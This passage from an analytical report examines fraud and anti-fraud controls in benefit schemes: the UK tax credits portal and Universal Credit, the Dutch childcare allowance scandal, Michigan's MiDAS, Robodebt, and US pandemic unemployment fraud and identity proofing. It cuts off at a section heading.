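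HMRC also said that it had stopped £409 million of suspected organised fraud, about three-quarters of the £540 million it knew of. This slightly overstates how well the controls worked, because HMRC counted as prevented everything a stopped claim would have collected over the rest of the year, including £96 million on claims it had already begun to pay. At the portal, where the attack was concentrated, HMRC stopped fewer than half of the false claims before payment.

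Ordinary error and fraud cost far more than the organised attack. HMRC investigated about 4,500 randomly chosen awards from 2003–04 and estimated that error and fraud had led it to overpay claimants by £1.06 billion to £1.28 billion, or 8.8% to 10.6% of the money paid. The £55 million lost through the portal was about 0.3% of a year's spending.

### Why expecting an attack did not produce controls

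Varney told the MPs that there had probably been attempts at fraud from the first day of tax credits. "Our working assumption was that we would be the target of attacks," he said, as quoted in Public Finance's *Huge level of tax credits fraud likely* (2005).

The government maintained that this expectation had shaped the design. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Thirty-fourth and Thirty-sixth to Thirty-ninth Reports* (2006), its formal reply to the MPs, stated that the original system included a comprehensive assessment of risk, and cited the closure as evidence that monitoring worked. This defence has some merit, since HMRC did look for organised fraud before payment, noticed the trend a year before the closure, and caught tens of thousands of false claims. But it had prepared for claims with wrong or suspicious details, and its screening could not reliably distinguish a real person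 from somebody else using that person's correct details.

The people running the scheme also had good reasons to keep claiming easy. Only 57% of eligible families claimed Family Credit, an older benefit for working families, in its first year, whereas 93% of eligible low-income families claimed Child Tax Credit in 2003–04. Primarolo told MPs in 2007 that the scheme's success lay in its "phenomenal take up". An identity check that required documents by post would have protected money but probably reduced take-up. HMRC could also measure take-up much sooner than fraud, because the law did not allow it to start investigating a random sample of awards until they were final. It had no full estimate of error and fraud until June 2006, more than three years after the launch.

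In 2004–05, only 16% of the compliance team's checks took place before payment. The MPs blamed this approach of paying first and checking later, and concluded that weak identity checks had made the problem worse.

Launch speed is harder to blame. The Register's *Tax credits portal to reopen in 2008* noted that the government launched the tax credit computer system despite warnings about inadequate testing. Haste may explain why the portal opened a month before the e-envoy's rules, but not why nobody applied those rules in the following 39 months. Losses seem to have been modest for most of that period, which probably made the portal look safer than it was. The large attack came only in the last four months, once criminals had identities in bulk.

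### Closing the channel

Closing the portal immediately stopped the attack on it. It also removed a route that had handled about 500,000 claims a year, although people could still claim by post, by telephone or in person, as the legal news service Out-Law reported. HMRC's other online services stayed open.

Criminals could exploit the remaining routes too. An HMRC insider described a fraud in which a caller posed as an existing claimant, changed the registered address, waited, and then changed the bank account. The real claimant noticed only when the payments stopped, and then failed the security questions because the thief had changed the answers. HMRC expected criminals to move to other channels after the closure, so it tightened its handling of paper claims and changes of circumstances and placed fraud specialists in its call centres.

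HMRC also checked more claims before paying them. The share of compliance checks made before payment rose to 45% in 2005–06, and 93% of these led to a change in the award. By contrast, most of the IRS's closed investigations in 1995 had led to no change. HMRC examined only the claims with the worst scores, which helps explain its better rate but also means it learned little about the rest. In its *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Second Report*, the Public Accounts Committee asked HMRC to test a sample of claims below the threshold as well, much as Sparrow had proposed for health insurers.

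The closure lasted far longer than HMRC had planned. In March 2007 Primarolo said that the technology to reopen the portal would be ready by 2008. In July 2014 HMRC (2014) announced that claimants could renew their tax credits online "for the first time". At first the service accepted renewals only from people with no change to report, according to TNS's *Enablers for and barriers to customer take up of digital tax credits* (2015), research done for HMRC. A renewal is safer than a new claim because the department already knows the claimant and has an account on file. HMRC appears never to have taken new claims online again before tax credits ended on 5 April 2025.

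### Universal Credit: paying before the interview

Tax credits ended because Universal Credit, a single monthly payment, was replacing them and four other benefits. People normally claim it online, and the first payment arrives about five weeks later. Many claimants cannot wait that long, so DWP offers an advance of up to the full estimated payment for the first month, which the claimant repays out of later payments. In 2018 DWP let people apply for the advance online, and it could pay within days based on what the applicant declared about rent and children.

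Criminals targeted the advance because it was the only part of the benefit that DWP paid quickly. In July 2019 BBC News reported that they had taken tens of millions of pounds. Some offered people a supposed government grant or cheap loan, used their details to claim Universal Credit, invented children to increase the advance, and kept much of the money. The victims were real people and their details were correct, so an identity check alone might not have caught the fraud. DWP expected the victims to repay the advance, and the new Universal Credit claim also ended any tax credits they were receiving.

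DWP kept the online claim but, from September 2019, required new claimants to attend a jobcentre interview before they could have an advance. The interviewer could ask about the children on the claim, and a victim who thought they had applied for a loan could learn that it was a benefit claim.

Six months later, DWP dropped the interview because of the pandemic. Nearly a million people claimed Universal Credit in the second half of March 2020, while jobcentres closed to routine visits. DWP moved staff to processing claims and accepted much of what claimants declared without the usual evidence, planning to check it later. It called this approach "trust and protect".

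DWP estimates overpayments each year by examining a random sample of claims. Its estimate for Universal Credit, which includes both fraud and error, was 9.4% of spending in 2019–20, close to the rate for tax credits in their first year. It rose to 14.5% in 2020–21 and 14.7% in 2021–22, then fell to 12.4% in 2023–24 and 9.7% in 2024–25.

The timing suggests that the easing of checks caused much of the rise in overpayment, but the people claiming changed as well. The pandemic brought in many self-employed workers and people with savings, whose claims are harder to get right. Most of the overpayment also came from real claimants who had not declared their earnings, savings or partners, and identity checks do little to prevent that. The overpayment rate stayed high after jobcentres reopened because people whose claims DWP had accepted in 2020 were still receiving money. DWP had to recheck those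 claims, and later set up a large programme to review existing claims, asking for bank statements and other evidence.

DWP could hardly have closed its website. Half a million tax credit claims a year could move to post and telephone, but in March 2020 only the online form could take a million Universal Credit claims in a fortnight. Adding a check kept the form open to honest claimants, but the check depended on an interview that staff could not hold when demand was highest. High demand could not weaken HMRC's closure in this way, but honest claimants were unable to claim tax credits online for as long as the scheme lasted.

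## Rushed anti-fraud systems: Michigan and the Netherlands

HMRC and DWP made honest claimants wait or travel to keep thieves out. The Dutch tax authority and Michigan's unemployment agency treated honest claimants worse, accusing large numbers of them of fraud and taking money from them. This kind of harm is often explained as an agency overreacting after criminals exploit its service. That explanation fits the Netherlands fairly well but Michigan badly.

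### Dutch allowances, paid first and checked later

Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of a nursery or childminder. The amount depends on income, and parents pay a share themselves, known as the personal contribution. The tax authority pays this and three other allowances in advance and works out the correct amounts later. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, about 583,000 households received the childcare allowance.

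The Dutch government introduced the allowances in a hurry, mainly because one of them had to be ready for a new healthcare system. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that ministers and MPs had given little thought to whether the tax authority could run the allowances. Until 2011 the authority's computers could check claims only after payment, sometimes five years later. Frans Weekers, a junior finance minister from 2010, testified that politicians had ordered the authority in 2006 not to check claims before paying them.

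The rules also left officials little room for leniency. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the authority had so many payments to make that it needed to process them mechanically.

### All or nothing

In 2009 the tax authority investigated several large childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, for suspected fraud. Some agencies offered "free" childcare, so parents never paid the personal contribution. The authority asked the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, whether it could cancel the whole allowance in such cases. The State Advocate recommended a smaller reduction and assessing each family individually, but thought a case could be made for full cancellation. The authority chose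 full cancellation without asking ministers, and the courts upheld it. The authority then applied the same rule to administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

Suppose a family received €10,000 in a year and could not account for a tenth of its own contribution. The law professor Marseille told the inquiry that the authority could have reclaimed a tenth of the allowance, €1,000, and that the courts would have accepted this. Instead it reclaimed all €10,000, which the parents had already spent on childcare. Parents with the lowest incomes faced the largest demands because they had received the largest allowances.

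Officials could also decide that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence. That parent could not get a personal repayment plan and had to repay in 24 equal instalments, or about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. If the parent could not pay, the authority could seize the family's car or force the sale of its home. The authority rejected around two-thirds of requests for a personal plan on these grounds, often without a second official checking the decision. A common reason was that the parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

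### The crackdown of 2013

In the spring of 2013 Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected housing and healthcare allowances using fake addresses and claimants who had registered in the country only briefly. The gang had exploited the practice of paying before checking. Weekers and two senior officials visited the staff who ran the allowances and told them enough was enough. Weekers then announced more checks before payment, particularly on applicants the authority had no records on, and warned parliament that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money.

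A new rule requiring one bank account number per application delayed payments to many people, and Weekers resigned over it in January 2014.

Parents who used childcare agencies suspected of fraud fared much worse. In August 2013 the authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to find organisers of large-scale fraud. When the team suspected an agency, officials often stopped the allowances of all its customers, sometimes without warning, and only then investigated the families. They could reclaim several years of payments over a single missing document.

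Hans Blokpoel, a senior official, described the customers of a suspect agency as 80% "bad" and 20% "good", figures he later testified were an assumption. Even if they had been right, one in five of the families whose allowances the authority stopped would have been innocent. In February 2014, managers accepted the approach and lowered the standard for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. In CAF 11, a case the National Ombudsman later investigated on behalf of 232 families, officials pursued the parents even though the authority and prosecutors had found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

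The authority received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to earn it back by reducing incorrect payments. In the last months of 2018, it assigned this work to staff who should have been handling parents' objections. As a result, its new director of benefits had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks.

#### What the risk model did

The authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff should check by hand. Developers trained it on past applications that had proved correct or incorrect, and it used several dozen indicators. One was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A government letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publication service, acknowledged that a second indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, also brought in nationality. (An adult who has recently moved to the country tends to have a new number.)

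In 2020 the data protection authority found that this use of nationality was discriminatory. The tax authority had already stopped using the model in November 2019 because, according to an earlier letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

The model caused only part of the harm. It unfairly affected who came under scrutiny, but officials had adopted the all-or-nothing rule years earlier and applied it themselves. The CAF team picked its targets by childcare agency. If parents had been required to repay only the amount of an error, a wrong flag would have done much less damage. The Council of State abandoned its support for the rule in October 2019, and the government replaced it with proportionate repayments that December.

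#### The families and their compensation

Estimates of the number of families harmed have risen. In early 2021, DutchNews (2021) reported that the authorities had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters. Three years later, DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) put the number of parents wrongly accused in the tens of thousands. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

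Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the inquiry's report in January 2021. The government had promised each family at least €30,000, or at least €300 million for every 10,000 families, while the authority had expected to earn back €25 million a year from its extra checks. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at a second parliamentary inquiry, were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

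### How MiDAS found fraud in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service and more accurate data among the system's goals. The agency had begun developing MiDAS with contractors in 2011 and wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw).

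The software looked for mismatches between a claimant's statements and an employer's records. One kind of mismatch was almost inevitable because people claimed benefit by the week while employers reported wages by the quarter. To handle this, the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over all its weeks. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and honestly claims benefit for the other nine. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden earnings in every week of the claim.

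After a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* records that claimants had ten days to answer. Certain answers, or no answer, automatically led to a finding of fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. After that, the agency could deduct the debt from wages, tax refunds or new benefits.

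Many people never saw the questions. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants alleged that the agency sent the questionnaires only to their online accounts, with no letter or email to alert them. People who had stopped claiming had little reason to log in. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a state lawyer disclosed in court that the agency also used MiDAS to search older claims, going back another six years.

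*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, includes two points that complicate this account. Four claimants who sued said they had not seen or had not received the questionnaires, but the agency's logs showed that somebody had been checking their accounts at around the relevant time. Seeing the questionnaire did not always help, however, because the court had found that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. The software contractor Fast Enterprises also argued that the agency had treated silence as fraud before the company was involved. If that is right, MiDAS applied an existing rule to far more people.

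### Penalties of 400%

State law set the penalty for fraud at four times the overpayment. A person who was overpaid $10,000 therefore owed $50,000 in repayment and penalties, plus interest. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl describes a former legal client, a disabled veteran, who had collected $8,946 in benefits and received a bill for more than $50,000.

Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. Bauserman protested in time and sent in information, but the agency still took a tax refund in June 2015. It concluded at the end of September that Bauserman had been eligible all along, and returned the money.

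Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013, missed the deadline because the notices went to an online account Broe no longer used. The agency assessed more than $8,000 and took Broe's tax refunds. It first rejected Broe's appeal as too late, then reconsidered and returned the money.

### How many findings were wrong

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases, after staff warned that it was finding fraud too often. A first review covered 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone and reversed 93% of them, a figure that news reports often apply to the whole system. The final review covered every finding between October 2013 and August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results, from which the numbers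 of reversals follow:

| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The agency began refunding $20.8 million. It said that in most of the reversed cases the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS had wrongly classed these improper payments as fraud, and the penalty depended on that classification.

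Averaged wages accounted for more of the reversals in the cases that staff had also handled, at 72% by the halfway point of that part of the review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Labor Department had by then disallowed averaging. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied wages week by week, and many employers did not. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been working while they claimed, so the 70% measures how many findings the agency could not support and probably somewhat overstates how many people were innocent.

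In the table, the reversal rate was about half as high for cases with human involvement, which suggests that the involvement helped. However, the cases that went to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. A 44% error rate is still very high for accusations that staff had handled.

The IRS's identity-theft filters are also wrong about half of the returns they flag. But a taxpayer flagged by mistake has to prove their identity and wait for a refund, whereas a claimant flagged by MiDAS could end up owing five times what they had received. Judging the harm therefore requires knowing what follows a flag, as well as the share of false positives.

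### What the courts decided

The agency had some warning. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy group, testified that the group had recommended against the decision trees that produced fraud findings and that nobody had heeded the advice. In September 2015 a Labor Department official told the agency that an automated system could not make a finding of fraud, which required a complete investigation. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, replied that staff had spent "countless hours" with the manuals and found no such limit. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes this exchange. In November 2015 the department formally found that the agency had broken federal rules.

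Moffett-Massey lost the post in January 2017, and the state apologised. Legislators later cut the penalty from 400% to 100%.

Claimants did better in the state courts than in the federal ones. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two supervisors, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, deciding only that they had broken no clearly established law. The four remaining claimants had not lost benefits they were receiving at the time, and the agency took money from them only months or years later, after they had had notice and a chance to appeal. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

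In the state case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Three months later the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. The settlement excluded everyone from whom the agency first collected money before 9 March 2015, because they had sued too late.

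Kohl, a law professor, objects that the agency still treats a finding as final if the claimant did not protest within 30 days, even if the claimant never received the finding. Kohl also objects that the agency was still deducting money from some people's wages and tax refunds. The agency kept using MiDAS for other work, and Kohl blames it for some of the trouble honest claimants had getting benefits during the pandemic.

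### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging error on a larger scale in a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took the annual income that the tax office held for each person on benefits and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared for a fortnight, officials asked them to explain the difference and raised a debt if they could not. People with irregular work were the most likely to be billed for money they did not owe. The government introduced the scheme to save money, not in response to an outside attack. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

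### Whether an attack came first

In the Netherlands, the Bulgarian gang's success led directly to new checks, and the CAF team followed within months. The gang had claimed housing and healthcare allowances, but the families who suffered most were claiming for childcare. The rule that ruined them was already four years old in 2013, though it too arose from suspected fraud, at the childminding agencies. Ministers were also cutting spending, and Weekers recalled a feeling that any money that went to the wrong people had to be saved somewhere else. The panic of 2013 brought many more parents under this rule.

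Nothing comparable seems to have happened in Michigan. Courts, auditors and the agency itself describe MiDAS as part of a plan to modernise, and mention no attack that prompted it. Kohl attributes the system to a general fear of fraud rather than to a particular scheme.

Another explanation is political. Bridge Michigan noted that the state launched MiDAS two years after restricting eligibility for benefits, and that the share of jobless people in Michigan who qualified later fell from 40% to 27%. Steve Gray, who had helped expose the scandal as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, said the low rate "was baked into the system". However, new laws alone could have lowered the rate. Money may also have mattered. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the launch, which gave the agency a reason not to look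 closely at its findings but does not prove that anyone intended the result.

Rushed development does not explain Michigan's case well either, since the agency spent about two years developing MiDAS. The accusations were rushed instead, and the software could produce them much faster than staff could correct them. Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire. Bauserman, who protested on time, waited almost ten months for the agency to admit its mistake.

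## Unemployment benefits in the pandemic

During the MiDAS years, Michigan's unemployment agency believed employers' wage records over claimants' word. In spring 2020, it and every other unemployment agency in the United States had to start paying a new benefit on the claimant's word alone.

Fifty-three agencies run unemployment benefits in the United States, one for each state and one each for Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Each runs its own programme on its own computers, within federal guidelines. Employers report what their workers earn, so an agency can normally check a claim against a wage record. It has no such record for freelancers and other self-employed people, who normally cannot claim. The CARES Act of 27 March 2020 created a separate benefit for them, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA).

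### What a claimant had to prove

Claimants of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) had to declare that one of 11 reasons connected with COVID-19, such as a closed workplace or a child's closed school, kept them from working. For the first nine months, they did not have to prove that they had ever worked. The state paid them its minimum weekly benefit for up to 39 weeks, according to *COVID-19* (2023), an audit for the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General.

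The minimum benefit was small, but anyone entitled to even $1 of unemployment benefit also received a federal supplement of $600 a week until the end of July 2020. Claimants could backdate their claims, so someone who applied at the start of August for the 17 weeks since late March could collect $10,200 in supplements alone.

The inspector general warned about self-certification in April 2020, less than a month after the law passed. In May the office argued that the law, read together with the older rules on disaster benefits, already required claimants to send proof of their work within 21 days. The Labor Department disagreed. "The risk for fraud is found in the statute itself," it replied in July, adding that it could not change what Congress had decided.

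On 27 December 2020, Congress changed the law to require documents and identity verification and to restrict backdating. By the end of that month, people had already filed 81% of the Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claims that states would ever approve. The new rules also took time to have an effect. Auditors checked 40 claims from early 2021 and found that states had paid 18 of them without the required documents.

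The design partly achieved its purpose. States paid about $131 billion in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and the Labor Department credits the benefit with keeping 5 million Americans out of poverty. States could not have checked those claimants against wage records, because none existed. The department could have asked for a tax return or a business licence, but staff would then have had to read tens of millions of documents.

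Unemployment agencies had few staff to spare, so when claims rose to ten times their earlier level within two or three weeks, they moved their fraud staff to processing claims. Of 50 agencies that answered a survey for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), 20 had skipped at least one check that the department required, such as comparing the people they paid with employers' reports of new hires. In April 2020 the White House budget office had told agencies to put speed first while balancing it against the risk of fraud, but some states followed only the first part of this guidance. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022) examined California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan and found that all four had suspended some of their eligibility and payment controls, although nobody had asked them to.

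### One stolen identity, many states

Ordinary unemployment insurance ties workers to the state where their employer reported their wages, but Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) did not. A thief with a stolen name, birth date and Social Security number could pose as a freelancer who had lost work in Ohio, Texas and Maine, and apply in all three states on the same afternoon. Checking the number with the Social Security Administration did not expose the fraud, because the number was genuine.

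The state agencies' association ran a shared database that could detect when the same person claimed benefits in several states. In March 2020, 3 of the 53 agencies were using that feature. Two years later, 43 were using it.

The inspector general's investigators could also have looked for patterns across states, but they did not have the data. Until August 2021, the Labor Department interpreted its rules as not requiring states to hand over claims records, and in the meantime the inspector general issued subpoenas.

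The subpoenaed records show how the fraud worked. For the 2022 audit, the Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 214 people whom the four states had paid between late March and the end of September 2020. It judged that 25 of them were probably fraudsters, who had received about $18,600 each on average. Another nine looked like victims of identity theft. Auditors then searched for other claims that shared an address, email, telephone number or bank account with these people, and found 951 claims in 28 states. The states had stopped 495 of them and paid the other 456, or 48%, a total of $7.1 million. (Thieves at the British tax credits portal had succeeded 53% of the time.)

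One of the 25 people in the sample gave a three-bedroom house as their address, and 90 other claims listed the same house. That person's email address appeared on 145 more claims. California paid 87 of these claims, for $1.57 million in all. It could not verify the identity of the person in the sample and stopped paying them 164 days after the first payment.

The Office of Inspector General searched 12 million PUA claims nationwide for warning signs and found them on 10.8%. About 765,000 claims, or 6.1%, used a Social Security number that also appeared on a claim in another state. A similar number used a suspicious email address. Only 35,000 used a dead person's number, so a check against death records, the most obvious screen, would have caught few of the suspicious claims.

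### The estimates and the quarrels over them

Nobody disputes that thieves took a great deal. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | Whose | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | The states, to March 2023 | Overpayments that states investigated and classed as fraud |
| $45.6 billion | Office of Inspector General, 2022 | Payments on claims with warning signs |
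| Over $60 billion | GAO, 2022 | Fraud, projected from the rate in ordinary insurance |
| $100–135 billion | GAO, 2023 | Fraud, estimated from a sample and a statistical model |
| At least $191 billion | Inspector general, 2023 | Improper payments, including honest error |
| $400 billion | Chief executive of ID.me, 2021 | Fraud, by an unexplained method |

The fraud totals that states reported depended as much on how hard they looked for fraud as on how much occurred. California received $32 billion for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) and reported that $2.5 million of it, less than 0.01%, was overpaid because of fraud. The 2022 audit estimated from a sample that fraud accounted for 19.2% of the PUA and supplement money that California paid. Colorado received $2.6 billion for PUA and reported $378 million in fraud overpayments. The District of Columbia reported more in fraud overpayments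 than in total overpayments, which is impossible because the total includes fraud.

GAO made its first estimate in December 2022 by applying the low end of the Labor Department's fraud rate for ordinary unemployment insurance to pandemic spending, and warned readers to treat the result with caution. Nine months later it published a larger estimate, which the Labor Department disputed. This time GAO compared a sample of payments with other federal databases and modelled how claims should have moved with the economy. Any such method is weakest on doubtful cases, because someone has to judge how often a suspicious payment is really fraud. But the ordinary fraud rate did not cover Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the program that lost the most, so one would expect an estimate well above $60 billion.

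The inspector general, Larry Turner, told Congress in February 2023 that at least $191 billion of the $888 billion paid in benefits could have been improper. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Tab rises for misused covid jobless benefits* explained that officials had applied a misspending rate from a survey to the wider total. That rate was 21.52%, according to The Fiscal Times, and Turner thought the true one was higher. Applying the department's previous rate, 18.71%, to $872.5 billion gives an earlier figure of $163 billion. The routine survey behind that rate did not cover PUA, and the department had let states suspend it for the first three months of the new programmes, when they were least prepared.

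The $191 billion figure is an estimate of improper payments, not fraud, and may well be too low. Turner said only that a "significant portion" of it was fraud. The Washington Examiner headline *Watchdogs say federal unemployment fraud likely topped $191 billion* conflated the two, but the article did not.

#### Why 35.9% is not a fraud rate

In August 2023, almost two years after Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) ended, the Labor Department estimated that 35.9% of the program's payments had been improper. Overpayments made up 17 percentage points and underpayments 1.5. The other 17.4 points were payments that reviewers could not classify as proper or improper. The department wrote that the figure should not be treated as an estimate of fraud.

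Improper payments can far exceed losses to fraud. The Office of Inspector General estimated that 67.9% of the PUA and supplement money Michigan paid in the first six months was improper, but that only 3.9% went to likely fraudsters. The main reason for the gap was that a Michigan form left out the required question about whether the claimant was able and available to work, which made payments to people who had never been asked improper. By the time federal officials pointed this out in June 2020, the state had paid about $4.6 billion.

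#### The $400 billion claim

In June 2021 Blake Hall, the chief executive of ID.me, told the news site Axios that the country had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims. That would be about 45% of all the benefits paid, and three times GAO's highest figure. ID.me was selling identity checks to the states at the time. Democrats leading two House committees investigated the company and later called its claims about fraud baseless.

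### How fast the states launched

Labor Department officials said that a swift rollout of a new government benefit normally takes 30 to 48 months. According to the 2021 audit, which collected dates from 52 jurisdictions, the states started paying Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) an average of 38 days after the law passed. Thirty jurisdictions took more than 30 days. New Hampshire took three days, Kentucky six and New York ten. At the slow end, Nevada took 60 days, Kansas 61 and Delaware 63.

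California, which lost heavily to fraud, took 32 days to launch. That was close to the average of 33 days for all but four island jurisdictions, which took between 89 and 111 days and raise the overall average.

Modern computer systems helped states start the new programmes sooner. States that had finished modernising started PUA eight days sooner on average than those still planning to. They also started a companion programme, which gave extra weeks of benefit to people who had used up their ordinary insurance, 15 days sooner. Money was another constraint. One state received a grant of about $350,000 to set up PUA but spent more than $4 million.

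The Office of Inspector General said that launches taking more than 30 days were unreasonably long for people who could not pay their bills. In the same audit, it criticised states for skipping checks, though state officials told the auditors that the short time made it hard to put enough controls in place beforehand. Both criticisms are fair, but a state could hardly have launched within 30 days and also completed the checks.

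### Did slower states lose less?

If a short launch time caused the losses, states that took longer should have lost a smaller share. The 2021 audit gives each state's launch time and the 2023 audit gives the share of its benefits that went to claims with warning signs. The two can be matched for 45 jurisdictions:

| Days from the law to the first PUA payment | Jurisdictions | Average share of benefits with warning signs |
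|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 21 | 5.8% |
| 31 to 39 | 12 | 5.5% |
| 40 or more | 12 | 9.9% |

Three of the slowest states, Arizona (45 days), Nevada (60) and Kansas (61), had the country's highest shares of benefits paid on suspicious claims, at about 17% each. New Hampshire and New York, among the fastest, had 2.0% and 3.4%. In the 2022 audit's four states, the fraud rate was also higher the later a state started paying: 2.2% in Kentucky, which paid first, then 3.9% in Michigan, 7.8% in Georgia and 19.2% in California.

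The available data do not support the idea that the states that rushed most lost the most. They also do not show that slowness caused fraud or that speed prevented it. Warning signs are not proof of fraud, and the data from some states are fragmentary. Virginia received about $2 billion for PUA but sent in records covering less than $2 million of benefits. The 2022 audit covered only 214 cases across four states. Poor computer systems might also have made a state both slow to launch and bad at catching thieves. States with modernised systems had a slightly lower average share with warning signs, 6.3% against 7.2%, but the difference is too small to mean much. The data cannot settle whether a given state would have lost less by waiting.

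In the 2022 audit's sample, 22 of 98 PUA claimants were likely fraudsters, compared with 3 of 116 people on ordinary unemployment insurance. The same agencies paid both groups in the same six months, and both received the $600 supplement. The big difference was that ordinary claimants had wage records, while PUA claimants certified their own eligibility. Warning signs appeared on 10.8% of PUA claims, but on only 0.8% of claims in the extra-weeks programme, which required a work record.

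This comparison is also flawed, because thieves choose the easiest target. Without PUA, some of them would have attacked ordinary insurance harder, so its low rate partly reflects the fact that PUA was an easier target. But their preference for PUA is also a reason to think the missing check mattered. The extra-weeks programme took 12 days longer to launch than PUA on average, but that delay is a poor explanation for a thirteenfold difference.

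### What identity proofing changed

Between March 2020 and September 2021, 30 states hired companies such as ID.me to verify claimants' identities. Applicants typically photographed their face and a driving licence or passport with a phone, or spoke to staff on a video call. Indiana and Georgia began in September 2020, Massachusetts in March 2021 and Delaware in June 2021. Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*, used these staggered start dates to measure the effect of the checks.

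#### Sorting the cards

The economists studied 35 million transactions, made from January 2019 to September 2021 on about 84,000 debit cards that had each received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits. They had no list of known fraudsters, so they grouped cards that were used in similar ways with k-means clustering, an algorithm that doesn't need examples of known fraud.

The analysis first separated out the 23% of cards that had received unusually large benefits. Among these, it identified cards whose holders withdrew an abnormal share of their money in cash, and split them by how soon after each payment they withdrew it. About half the high-benefit cards showed nothing unusual and went back into the comparison group with the other cards.

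The economists labelled the two remaining groups suspicious. Cards in these groups received about twice as much benefit as other cards. In the faster group, holders withdrew cash an average of 14 hours after a payment, and cash made up 61% of their spending. One suspicious card received more than $67,000 in a year, of which $57,000 was withdrawn at cash machines and bank branches.

Some reasonable tests supported the "suspicious" label. Suspicious cards were more common in cities where more people reported identity theft, and their number tracked employment less closely than the number of ordinary cards did. In the four states where the data separate the two programmes, suspicious cards received 20% of the PUA money and 13.3% of the money from the other programme.

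#### The result

Of the 41 usable states in the sample, 23 introduced identity proofing during the period. The economists compared payments in the six months before and after each of these states introduced it with payments over the same months in states that had not. Because benefits were rising and falling everywhere at the time, they counted only the change beyond that in the comparison states as the effect of identity proofing.

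Payments to suspicious cards fell by 27%, and the number of suspicious cards receiving benefits fell by 20%. Payments fell more for cards with fast withdrawals (30%) than for those with slower ones (25%). The decline began as soon as the identity check was introduced, with no sign of one beforehand, and reached about 40% in later months. Payments to ordinary cards did not change significantly. Neither did payments to people collecting wages and benefits at the same time, which makes sense because checking a face and a passport verifies identity, not employment.

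Suspicious cards received 11.3% of the benefits in the sample. If the share was the same across the country, thieves took $32.7 billion from PUA and ordinary insurance, excluding the $600 supplement. Khetan and colleagues estimate that identity proofing saved $1.8 billion in the states that used it, and would have saved $9 billion if every state had started in March 2020. They put the costs at less than $60 million for state contracts with ID.me and $187.5 million for the time of 30 million applicants, at 15 minutes each. Together, these costs are less than a seventh of the $1.8 billion estimate.

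#### How far to trust it

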